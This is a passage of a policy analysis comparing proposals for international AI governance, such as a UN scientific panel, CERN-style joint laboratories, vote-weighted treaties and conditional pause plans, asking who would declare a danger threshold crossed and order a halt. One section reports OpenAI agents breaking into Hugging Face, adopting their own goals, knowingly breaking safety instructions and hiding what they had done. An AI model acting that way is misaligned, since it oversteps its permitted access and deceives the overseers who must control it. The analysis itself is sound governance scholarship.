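A Council would make the political decisions, including where to draw the lines between these levels and how to enforce them. A Commission would assess how risky various types of AI are, using capability tests and proxies such as compute, and keep the assessments up to date. It would advise the Council and an Agency. The Agency would write the licensing standards, accredit national safety bodies and monitor compliance. Of the five powers, the Commission would have a share in gathering the evidence and making the finding,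 but it could not set the trigger, order a halt or block one.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a rule for disagreement among experts, which the Conditional Treaty lacks. Where scientists cannot agree, the Commission should produce a reasonable range of estimates, and the most conservative should inform the decision. For example, the Council might accept a one in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, the limit Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite for severe core damage in a nuclear plant. Suppose three research groups put the chance for a new type of model at one in 50,000, one in 20,000 and one in 2,000. The middle estimate is within the limit, but the most cautious is five times the limit, so the Council should treat the model as too dangerous. This gives developers a reason to pay for better risk research, since a narrower range could lead the Council to lift the restriction without any change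 to the model.

Under the rule, the outcome can also depend on which estimates count as "reasonable". If somebody ruled the estimate of one in 2,000 unreasonable, the model would pass. Cass-Beggs and colleagues don't say who would make that decision. If the Commission did, scientists who were supposed only to advise could often settle the outcome by choosing which of their colleagues' estimates to count.

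The paper contains no rules on who sits on the Council or how it votes, so it is unclear whether one government could block a restriction. The Commission rates types of system, but it is also unclear who decides which type an unreleased model belongs to. National licensing bodies would probably decide this, at least for models that need a licence. Cass-Beggs and colleagues call their suggestions preliminary, and their list of unsolved problems includes how safety assurance could be measured, "and by whom".

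### The UN's panel and its mandate

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, in its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appoints them on the Secretary-General's recommendation. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

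The panel's task is to synthesise "existing research" in one annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and in shorter thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. It has only a small part of one of the five powers, because it can collect published evidence but has no right to enter a laboratory or test a model. It cannot set a trigger, order a halt or block one. Its members may write that a danger exists, but this is not a finding because it has no legal consequence. The mandate also excludes military AI, so the panel would have no authority to assess a dangerous model trained by a defence ministry.

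The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, perhaps because the panel cannot oblige governments to do anything. Governments also kept some control over the panel's future, since the Assembly may reconsider the terms of reference during its eighty-second session, which begins in 2027.

### What the panel did in 2026

The UN General Assembly appointed the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February, for a term that runs until February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The panel's first assessment, the *Preliminary Report* published on 1 July, covers seven subjects, from AI science to child safety. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The members also wrote that policymakers need evidence, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to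 act. This problem would affect any capability trigger.

The panel then discussed the report with governments at a meeting in Geneva. It will present its next annual report in May 2027.

The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published on 21 September, was about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the agents had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel concluded that basic cybersecurity failures partly explained the break-in, but it was more worried that present training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

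The brief also defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This is close to a capability trigger, and a treaty could adopt it. But the panel did not say that any system had reached this point. Its members wrote that stopping the agents this time was no assurance of future control. They declined to predict a severe loss of control, but added that the uncertainty was not evidence of safety. The brief therefore gives a good account of the danger but does not tell an official whether to halt a training run.

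The brief appeared about two months after the break-in, which is fast for 40 people. They released it as an unedited advance version to have it ready for the General Assembly. By then OpenAI had paused its largest training run, resumed it and released Astra.

| Power | Conditional Treaty | Framework Convention | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the trigger | Safety institutes | Council | No role |
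| Gathering the evidence | Institutes, other public bodies, accredited private auditors | Commission, Agency and accredited national bodies | Reads existing research |
| Making the finding | Institutes, with no voting rule | Commission rates types of AI; nobody named for single models | May assess, without legal effect |
| Ordering the halt | Network in the abstract, states in the provisions | Council | No role |
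| Blocking the order | Not stated | Not stated | No role |
| Default | Unclear when tests are inconclusive | Most conservative reasonable estimate | Work continues |

### Whether the question is scientific

The case for letting experts decide depends on three premises. The most basic is that whether a capability trigger has been reached is a scientific question, which is plainly true in part. For example, whether a model can find and exploit an unknown flaw in a well-defended system is a matter of fact, and a minister's opinion about it should count for little.

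But a treaty also needs someone to decide how much risk is too much. Cass-Beggs and colleagues deliberately separate this question from the estimate of risk, which they leave to "the best available science". They want political debate to concentrate on how much risk society will tolerate. They would also have governments weigh a system's dangers against its benefits, such as faster medical research. Experts in computer science are not specially qualified to decide how many lives saved by new drugs would justify a small chance of catastrophe. The Conditional Treaty combines the two questions, because an institute that calls a risk "unacceptable" is judging both how large the risk is and whether people should bear it.

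Experiments also cannot settle who should bear the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues contrast two positions. Righetti assumes that officials will have to show that a model is dangerous, and he suggests designing tests whose results would persuade the public, such as a randomised trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil think developers should have to produce evidence of safety, as other dangerous industries do, though they accept that nobody can yet fully explain how a system reaches its conclusions. Two scientists who agree on every test result could therefore still give opposite verdicts if they disagree about who bears the burden of proof.

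The premise therefore supports giving experts responsibility for the evidence and much of the finding, but not letting them set the trigger alone. An agreement could reduce the problem by having governments write a narrow trigger in advance, including who must prove what, so that scientists would only have to say whether the test results met it.

### Whether experts would agree

The UN's panel of 40 AI experts has agreed on many findings. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel laureate who co-chairs it, said that its members came from 37 countries and that it required broad scientific consensus before including a finding (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). The panel's September brief shows that such a group can also agree within weeks on what went wrong in a particular incident.

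Experts disagree much more about forecasts. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that the people building AI thought it might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. An engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July said it might already be too late to avoid this. Asked about such statements at the launch of the panel's brief, Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive and panel member, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Ressa thought the truth was "far more nuanced". The other co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolation.

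Coxon described what developers thought possible by 2030, and Barral objected to the emphasis on fear without giving a probability of her own, so they did not exactly contradict each other. But both have worked at leading laboratories with similar technology, and they came to very different views of how alarmed the public should be. If a treaty ordered a halt once there was a serious chance of catastrophe before 2030, a panel containing both of them could not make that finding under the consensus standard that Ressa described. Under the rule that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose, Coxon's view would prevail and trigger the halt, provided that somebody had accepted his view as reasonable.

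Experts are more likely to agree on narrow questions, such as whether a model escaped from a hardened browser last week, than on what its successors will do in four years. Even measurements can be disputed, since the research organisation METR has published three different readings for a single model. Drafters who want experts to decide quickly should therefore base triggers on abilities that people can observe, although such triggers would be met only after the abilities had appeared.

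Conflicts of interest can also cause disagreement. The UN's rules limit how many panel members may share an employer but do not exclude company staff, and Barral works for a developer whose models the panel may have to discuss. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reports close links between the panel and donors who financed AI companies the panel has assessed. This is one outlet's investigation, and links to donors do not show that anyone changed a conclusion. The September brief was critical of OpenAI. But if a panel could stop a company's training run, its members' employers and funders would matter far more than they do now, and governments on the losing side of a decision would cite them.

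### Whether governments would obey

Under the Conditional Treaty, a government would have to stop one of its own companies if the safety institute it funds found that a capability trigger had been reached. The provisions contain no penalty for a government that does nothing. Scholefield and colleagues think trade and shared benefits are the most promising incentives, but discuss them mainly as ways to get countries to sign. A government that wanted to avoid a pause might be able to do so without openly defying its institute, by appointing a more agreeable director or cutting the testing budget before the verdict.

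The Framework Convention would do better here, because its Council could apply sanctions. But governments would again be the judges, as they are on the IAEA's Board, where some have voted for reasons that had little to do with what the inspectors found.

*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) argues that governments need scientific assessments that fit political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He cites climate change and biodiversity as evidence that balancing the two needs can lead to collective action, and he argues that institutions that lose the balance also lose their authority. He is writing about panels that advise, and the balance would be much harder to keep if a panel could halt a valuable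 project, because governments would have much stronger reasons to control who sat on it.

Many governments would have little choice but to rely on outside experts. *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, in The Standard, reports a UN panel's finding that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. These countries' agreement would make the experts' decisions more legitimate but could not stop much training. According to the panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. The effect of the decisions would therefore depend mostly on whether the United States and China complied, and those two governments have the most expertise of their own to dispute them.

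Some governments want to go further than an advisory panel. On the day of the September brief, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control, and indicated that an independent supervisory body was needed. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also drew attention to a call for an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Somebody would have to announce that a threshold had been crossed, and the call as reported doesn't specify who. The announcement would lead to a meeting of governments, which would still have to decide whether to stop the work.

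## One joint laboratory that rules on its own models: CERN-for-AI designs

Safety institutes and expert panels evaluate models that others own, so they depend on the owners for access. Other proposals would have governments build the most advanced models together in one laboratory, which would decide when its own work had become too dangerous to continue. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded.

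### How CERN decides

CERN's member states govern it through a Council. Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each state has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority of the states present and voting. Approving a new research programme needs the votes of two-thirds of all member states, as does appointing or dismissing the Director-General, who runs the laboratory. In a council of 24 members, 16 would have to vote for a new accelerator, so nine could block it by voting against it or abstaining.

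In practice the Council tries to get as close as possible to unanimity, according to CERN's *Our Governance*. How much a member pays counts only in a narrow area. The Finance Committee's recommendations on the annual budget need the support of members who together pay two-thirds of the contributions.

An AI laboratory could copy CERN's division of labour, in which governments approve programmes and a director carries them out. The CERN Convention defines each accelerator programme partly by the machine's energy, and changing that definition takes another two-thirds vote. An AI laboratory's council could approve a training run of a stated size before it began.

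CERN's Convention has no procedure for halting work that turns out to be dangerous. Under its rules of procedure (CERN, 2023), members get ten days' notice of an extraordinary Council session, though the President may waive the notice in cases of extreme urgency. OpenAI, by comparison, gives its staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. In an AI laboratory, the most urgent decisions would therefore fall to the director.

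The Convention also requires CERN to publish its results and to stay out of military work. A laboratory whose models could break into well-defended computers could not publish everything. According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, CERN has historically concentrated on fundamental science, not technical standards or benchmarks. CERN is a poor precedent for judging whether a jointly built system is safe, though it is a good one for governments building something expensive together.

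### A laboratory with the sole right to build

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest design. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban training runs elsewhere above a compute threshold.

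Hausenloy and colleagues argue that checking a finished model is too late, because its abilities can grow quickly during training. They say someone must watch the run constantly and be able to abort it, and they think this requires putting all such work in one closely controlled facility.

MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, the strongest at the time, and try to build provably safe versions. If it succeeded, it would slowly move to more capable models. "If it is not proven safe, MAGIC would stop building" and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. The burden of proof therefore falls on those who want to continue.

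Hausenloy and colleagues don't say who would judge that proof. Their plan has no council, director or voting rule, and they leave aside the political feasibility of the ban and the rules for enforcing it. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, gives the decision to "world leaders and AI experts", who would have to determine that an innovation was safe and beneficial. It doesn't explain what happens if the leaders and the experts disagree.

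No one can yet produce such proof, so under a strict reading MAGIC might never get past its first stage. Its scientists or members would soon be tempted to accept strong evidence instead, and whoever could approve that change would in effect set the trigger.

Governments might also have trouble checking the laboratory's reasoning. Hausenloy and colleagues want many countries to join the ban, but they would limit the most advanced research to a few people and vet findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries. This caution is reasonable, because a method for getting more ability out of a small model could make the largest models far more dangerous. But a government might then have to vote on a run without seeing the evidence.

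### One laboratory among many

Other designs would add a publicly controlled developer to the existing ones. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed blueprint for such a laboratory, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. The laboratory's initial members would be EU and European Economic Area countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. It would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years and aim to make AI more trustworthy and Europe more competitive.

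A Member Representative Board of political representatives would approve major decisions to train larger models or release them. Each country's voting power could depend partly on its investment. Major decisions would need a supermajority, and the founders would negotiate its size. A Scaling and Deployment Board of independent experts would advise the governments and audit the laboratory's safety rules, and would not answer to the Executive Director, who runs the laboratory.

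The laboratory's leadership and expert board would draft a Safety and Security Framework containing the capability triggers, and the governments would approve it. Security and release standards would tighten as models passed set levels of ability, for example in synthetic biology. Petropoulos and colleagues don't say who would determine that a model has passed a level. They make the expert board and the Director of Security jointly responsible for seeing that staff follow the framework, so those two would probably decide. However, the Executive Director can dismiss the Director of Security, and the blueprint has no rule for settling a disagreement between the Director of Security and the board.

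It is also unclear who could halt a run already under way. The governments would receive quarterly reports and stay out of daily operations. Starting a much larger run would clearly need their approval, but continuing one after a worrying test might count as a daily matter for the Executive Director to decide. A government that relied on the quarterly reports might learn of the test as much as three months later.

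The blueprint proposes releasing models in three stages. The laboratory would at first publish its models for anyone to use, then license riskier ones to qualified companies. Once models raised extreme security concerns, it would keep them on its own computers and sell access. Petropoulos and colleagues expect this could bring in more than the research programmes cost. The laboratory's most dangerous models could then be its best source of income when its governments had to decide whether to restrict them.

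Petropoulos and colleagues anticipate that the institution may have to change. A Responsible Governance Plan would list triggers for adding new checks, such as more oversight of a very consequential release. In one passage, both the governments and the Executive Director must approve the plan, but in another the governments have the final say. If the director's consent is required, the director could block limits on the director's own power.

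Because this laboratory would be one developer among many, the EU's AI Act would still apply to it, and the blueprint bases the safety framework on the code of practice under that law. The laboratory would therefore have an outside regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. But the blueprint also suggests giving the Commission a tie-breaking seat on the governments' board, so the Commission could end up supervising a laboratory it helped to run.

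A halt at this laboratory would not stop anyone else. Its trigger would work much like OpenAI's, with governments in place of the company's leadership. The same would be true of the partnership of "bridge powers" that *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes. The paper calls for them to form it before their dependence on others deepens, and cites CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

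European officials have shown interest in laboratories of this second type. Petropoulos and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, called for a CERN-like institution for AI. The Commission later announced the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which the Centre for Future Generations thinks could become the research hub of such an institution if it is well designed. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of the pan-European research centre Europe needs. This debate is about science and technological sovereignty, and a laboratory designed for those aims might not have a strong rule for stopping.

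### Agreeing on the rules before scaling up

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, from December 2024, Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, outlined a plan for a joint project that falls between a monopoly and one more competitor. A few companies and countries would start by pooling some resources and gradually build the world's leading project. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Competing with the project might eventually become illegal, but the plan does not depend on a ban.

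Under Brundage's plan, members would first build highly secure chips and data centres, then work together on safety, then train models well beyond human intelligence, and finally share the benefits around the world. Before training those models, they would agree on a common scaling policy, which sets the tests and safeguards that models need as they become more capable. They would also agree on how much risk to accept, with advice from experts, governments and the public. For example, they might decide whether to accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level of capability.

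This order helps because the members would have to agree on the limit before anyone had a finished model to defend. They could still weaken it later, and Brundage leaves open who would decide whether a model exceeded the agreed risk and how the members would vote. He suggests requiring broader agreement for higher-stakes decisions.

Brundage warns that a company or country with a secret project could use its votes to delay the joint laboratory while its own project caught up. A vote to halt might then come from a rival rather than a government worried about safety. He suggests choosing people at random to make some decisions, since they would have no stake beyond humanity's continued survival. Such a panel could reasonably decide how much risk the public should bear, but it would depend on the laboratory's scientists to tell it how large the risk was.

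Brundage expects that the project could "slow down for a bit" if the members could not solve the safety problems in time. How long it could do so would depend on how capable the outsiders were. He accepts that the laboratory alone would not be enough.

### Votes in proportion to money

Governments may not accept one vote each when some of them pay far more. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. Each country's votes depended on its use of the system, which the members first estimated from international telephone traffic.

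The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so the United States needed some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the additional votes required fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed within 60 days. The European members could therefore delay those decisions but not block them permanently if Canada, Australia and Japan sided with the United States.

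In practice, Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. The permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%. Forethought, a research organisation, takes this as evidence that the United States can accept some allied control over an important technology, but acknowledges that AGI has higher stakes and more important military uses. Intelsat's members also never had to decide whether their satellites were too dangerous to launch, which is the kind of decision a capability trigger would require.

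Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this design into a draft treaty, which it describes as a work in progress. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and eventually superintelligence. Members would agree not to do frontier training outside the project without permission, so it would have something close to MAGIC's monopoly. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

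Votes would follow ownership shares. The United States would have 52%, the eight other founders 15% between them, and countries that follow the project's rules 10%, with the remaining 23% for sale to other members. Companies could buy shares but could not vote. Ordinary decisions would need more than half the votes and major ones two-thirds. If countries bought the whole 23%, the votes would work out as follows.

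| Who votes in favour | Share of votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails |
| United States and the eight other founders | 67% | Passes | Just passes |
| United States and all the non-founders | 85% | Passes | Passes on votes alone |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails |

Releasing a model is a major decision, so the United States would need about 14.7 percentage points of the vote from the 48 that other countries held. That is roughly 31% of their votes, almost the same proportion as Intelsat's 12.5 points out of 39.9. Forethought's main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders (six of nine) to agree, so four small founders could block a release that had 90% of the votes. The draft treaty in the appendix omits the founder requirement.

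Without the condition, the allies could lose their check. If companies bought the entire 23%, only 77 points would carry votes. If the members counted only those, the American 52 would amount to 67.5%, enough for the United States to make every major decision alone. The tenth reserved for countries outside the project might also carry no votes, since Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. The American share would then be about 78%.

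Forethought's list of major decisions does not include starting, pausing or resuming a training run. Members would adopt a scaling policy by a two-thirds vote, but applying it to a particular run might be an ordinary decision. In that case, the United States could continue a run even if a test suggested that the half-trained model was dangerous and every other member voted to stop.

The list does include "enforcement" of the project's agreements. If that covers the scaling policy, a halt would need two-thirds of the vote, so the United States could still block a halt but could no longer order one alone. Either way, the allies' votes could help block the release of a finished model but could not stop its training if the United States objected.

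The allies could also intervene through kill switches in the data centres, which would be spread across several founding countries, with half the computing power in the United States. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to the switches, which Forethought includes in case the United States tried to seize the project. Forethought does not say whether one leader could use a switch alone. If so, New Zealand could override the voting rules and stop a run that 98% of the votes supported.

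Forethought explicitly says who would make one finding. An expert committee would, if necessary, decide when the project had reached AGI, which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The finding would not halt the work, but a permanent treaty would then have to be negotiated within five years, or by 2045 if that came sooner.

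| Power | MAGIC | Centre for Future Generations | Brundage | Forethought (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the trigger | Proof of safety; nobody named to define it | Leadership and experts draft; governments approve | Members jointly, with public advice | Two-thirds of votes adopt a scaling policy |
| Gathering the evidence | The laboratory | The laboratory, with expert audits | Members test one another's models | Not stated |
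| Making the finding | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Expert committee, for AGI only |
| Ordering the halt | The laboratory; no office named | Governments for major scaling; director for daily matters | Not stated | Probably a majority vote; kill switches |
| Blocking the order | Not stated | Depends on the supermajority chosen | Not stated | United States |
| Default | Work stops without proof | Larger runs wait for approval | Work slows, for a limited time | No release without two-thirds; training may continue |

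### Whether one laboratory makes triggers easier to apply

Brundage argues that a project far ahead of its rivals can take its time, because it need not fear losing its lead during a short pause. That is a real benefit, but the lead would shrink as the pause went on. Suppose the laboratory's largest run used ten times as much computation as any outsider's, and the outsiders became three times as efficient each year, the rate that MIRI's drafters cite. If the laboratory stopped, the outsiders would catch up in about 25 months. If they also doubled their computation every year, they would catch up in about 15 months, or about seven if the laboratory's lead were only threefold.

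To get such a lead, Forethought would have the project fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. It accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for more control over when to stop and start. That is reasonable only if the members would use the control, because otherwise the laboratory would have shortened the time left to solve the safety problem.

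MAGIC's ban would remove the time pressure that outside developers create if everyone obeyed it. The laboratory would still need others to monitor the rest of the world. Signatories would have to verify one another's compliance, and cloud providers would have to block oversized training runs.

The argument that a joint laboratory would have better access to evidence is stronger. Its staff could examine a model at any point in its training without asking a company for permission or negotiating over trade secrets. Under Brundage's proposal, companies would test one another's models, which he says they generally do not do before release. The best testers from several companies would be more likely to find a dangerous ability than one company's testers alone.

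But the people running the project would see the better evidence first. At CERN, the Director-General is also the Council's secretary, helps its President prepare the agenda, and submits many of the documents on which it votes. CERN bars paid staff from serving as delegates, so they cannot vote, but they can still help prepare the votes. If an AI laboratory copied these rules, its director would have much influence over what the governments learned about a training run that might have to stop. The expert board in the Centre for Future Generations blueprint would help correct this, provided that its auditors could inspect unfinished models and report directly to the governments.

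A laboratory's leaders would also have reasons to continue that were unrelated to profit. They would have spent years on the project, and a long halt could look like failure. Expensive equipment would add to the pressure. Petropoulos and colleagues give AI chips an average life of four years, so a year of disuse would waste about a quarter of their value. Brundage replies that a paused laboratory could put its chips and staff to work on safety research or on useful applications of existing models. That would make stopping less wasteful, but members who had paid for the next model would still be disappointed.

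Those members would be the judges in most of these designs. Forethought would distribute profits in proportion to investment, so the country with the most votes would also have the most to gain from a release. Hausenloy and colleagues promise to share MAGIC's benefits equally, so every member would lose from a halt. Most governments on the IAEA's Board gain nothing when another country builds a reactor, but no member of a joint laboratory would be a disinterested judge of a model they all owned.

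#### The laboratory as judge of its rivals

An exclusive laboratory would also have power over other developers. Under Forethought's draft treaty, a member that wanted to train a model above a compute threshold would need the project's approval and would have to let the project verify that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. The project would therefore apply a capability trigger to its possible competitors. Its members would also vote on whether an outside country was in good standing and could keep trading in AI products. Even if they judged fairly, a country that lost access could reasonably suspect them of protecting their monopoly.

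Other designs separate building AI from supervising it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency to monitor national regulators, and a separate partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to develop AI. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a design in which a joint laboratory would carry out all frontier training. The laboratory would share its models with the world only under the supervision of a separate agency, which would also check that countries used their chips safely.

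The separate agency solves the problem of judging rivals, and it could also serve as an outside judge of the laboratory. Besides supervising the release of models, it would need access to unfinished ones and the power to halt a run, in case the danger arose during training. The safety institutes would have both powers under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The same governments would probably sit on both governing bodies, which would weaken the agency's independence unless its members included countries with no share in the laboratory.

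If governments have to create an independent agency anyway, they may not need the laboratory. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a LessWrong post, argues that the versions governments might accept would do little for safety, and that the versions that would help, such as a pause combined with a merger of all the companies, are probably unrealistic. It recommends a treaty with red lines first, then an inspection body. The post assumes that safety is held back mainly by a lack of enforcement and political will, not a lack of research. Supporters of MAGIC believe that researchers also need years of work on powerful models before anyone can say which ones are safe. If they are right, a laboratory under an outside agency would provide a place for that work, which red lines would not.

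## Conditional pause plans: who declares that the condition is met

Under a conditional pause plan, a government or company continues developing AI but promises to stop if some condition is met. Such a plan needs only that promise, whereas a joint laboratory needs a treaty, a budget and a site before its members can pause anything.

Some pauses begin when an AI system reaches a stated capability, so someone has to examine the system and decide whether it has. Others last only while rivals pause too, so someone has to judge what the rivals are doing, for example whether a Chinese company is still training large models in a data centre that American officials cannot enter.

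If the deciders wrongly clear a model, a dangerous run continues. If a government wrongly concludes that a rival is cheating, it resumes training and the rival follows, ending a pause that both wanted. False accusations threaten a long pause much more than a short one. Suppose two governments review each other's conduct once a month, each has a 5% chance of wrongly accusing the other, and the first accusation ends the pause. If both comply, the pause has a 90% chance of lasting one month and a 29% chance of lasting a year. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of lasting a year rises to 79%.

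### One month and a convention

*Idea*, by William MacAskill (2026), proposes a short pause. MacAskill presents the note as work in progress that he does not plan to take further. He is a philosopher at Forethought, the organisation behind the AGI project modelled on Intelsat. He expects AI to speed up technological development about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did, and calls this period of faster development the intelligence explosion.

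Under his plan, the United States would promise now to stop frontier AI development for one month when the explosion begins, and would host an international convention during that month. Delegates would draft treaties on limits to AI development and on subjects with little existing law, such as new weapons of mass destruction, resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and how to preserve democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

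Benchmarks, which could include scores on AI tests, investment in AI and economic statistics, would guide the decision that the explosion had begun. A panel of leading experts would "make the ultimate decision as to whether that threshold has been crossed", so it could overrule the benchmarks. This is sensible because developers can train models to do well on a known test. MacAskill wants the threshold to come before AI could take over or one country could dominate the rest, but late enough for politicians to see that an explosion might be near.

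He does not say who would appoint the experts or how many of them would have to agree. Development continues until they decide, so a divided panel would mean no pause. He also does not say which American office would order the companies to stop, or under what law.

Experts could easily have disagreed about the threshold in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Panel members who accepted his account might have declared the threshold crossed. Others might have waited for full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Amodei wrote in November that existing systems could not yet do this, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet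 With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to his proposals. One reader of MacAskill's note objected that the panel might announce an explosion because AI had met some benchmark, even though progress was not exploding.

#### Why a month

MacAskill chose a one-month pause because he assumes that the United States is well over a month ahead of its rivals and could stop for that long without losing its lead. He also thinks a month is politically possible, and that the convention could extend the pause if it needed more time. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A one-month pause would use up a twelfth to a sixth of such a lead, and more of a smaller one.

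A month's pause would hurt a single company far more, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A national pause would delay them all at once.

MacAskill concedes that the plan would fail if the explosion took only days or weeks, which he thinks very unlikely. He also concedes that rivals would gain a month in which to steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but he expects most of them to prefer a seat at the convention. To earn one, a country would have to verifiably pause its own frontier development and refrain from aggressive acts such as theft. The United States would pause whether or not other countries did, so a false accusation would exclude a country from the convention but would not restart the race. He does not say who would judge the other countries' conduct, but the United States, as host, probably would, since he expects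 it to be "calling the shots" anyway.

A month is very little time to write treaties; the UN's scientific panel took about two months to publish a brief on one incident. MacAskill answers that governments would do much of the drafting beforehand and that AI could help delegates deliberate. But legislatures would still have to ratify the treaties after the month ended, when American companies would be free to resume. Whether to extend the pause could therefore matter more than when to start it, and he gives no rule for extending it.

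### Plans from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support international work on technical and institutional tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development.

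The signatories did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they argued no company or country can slow down alone. Their concern was therefore with rivals' conduct. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation in its title to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by carrying on whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if they all stopped.

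The letter's request includes no capability trigger and does not specify who would judge models or rivals. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague. That is understandable in a request for tools that do not exist yet, but whoever builds the tools will determine what officials can measure, and so will limit which triggers an agreement can realistically use.

#### Evaluators inside the company

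Amodei's September essay set out three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

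The evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and training processes. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but he does not list stopping a training run among their duties. Bank supervisors can turn to a regulator with legal powers, but the September plan gave the evaluators no equivalent.

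Evaluators may be most useful for judging conduct. If every company had them, each could learn whether its competitors were keeping an agreed limit without relying on the competitors' own reports. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as expecting voluntary standards to work better with this kind of verification. However, in his outline of the steps, he does not say who would measure the rate of progress or declare that a company had exceeded the limit. He notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

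Anthropic has given six METR researchers such access since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have not delivered everything they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect.

#### A waiting period instead of a finding

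In November, Amodei proposed a legal "speed limit" that would start without any finding of danger. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop its successors, to give people time to study it. Somebody would still have to decide which models count as frontier models. Freedom Bunker reports that a "qualified agency" could extend the wait, which would otherwise end automatically.

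In an earlier essay, Amodei had already proposed outside testers and a government agency that could block models. He listed four dangers to test for: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. He modeled the agency on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can keep unsafe aircraft out of service.

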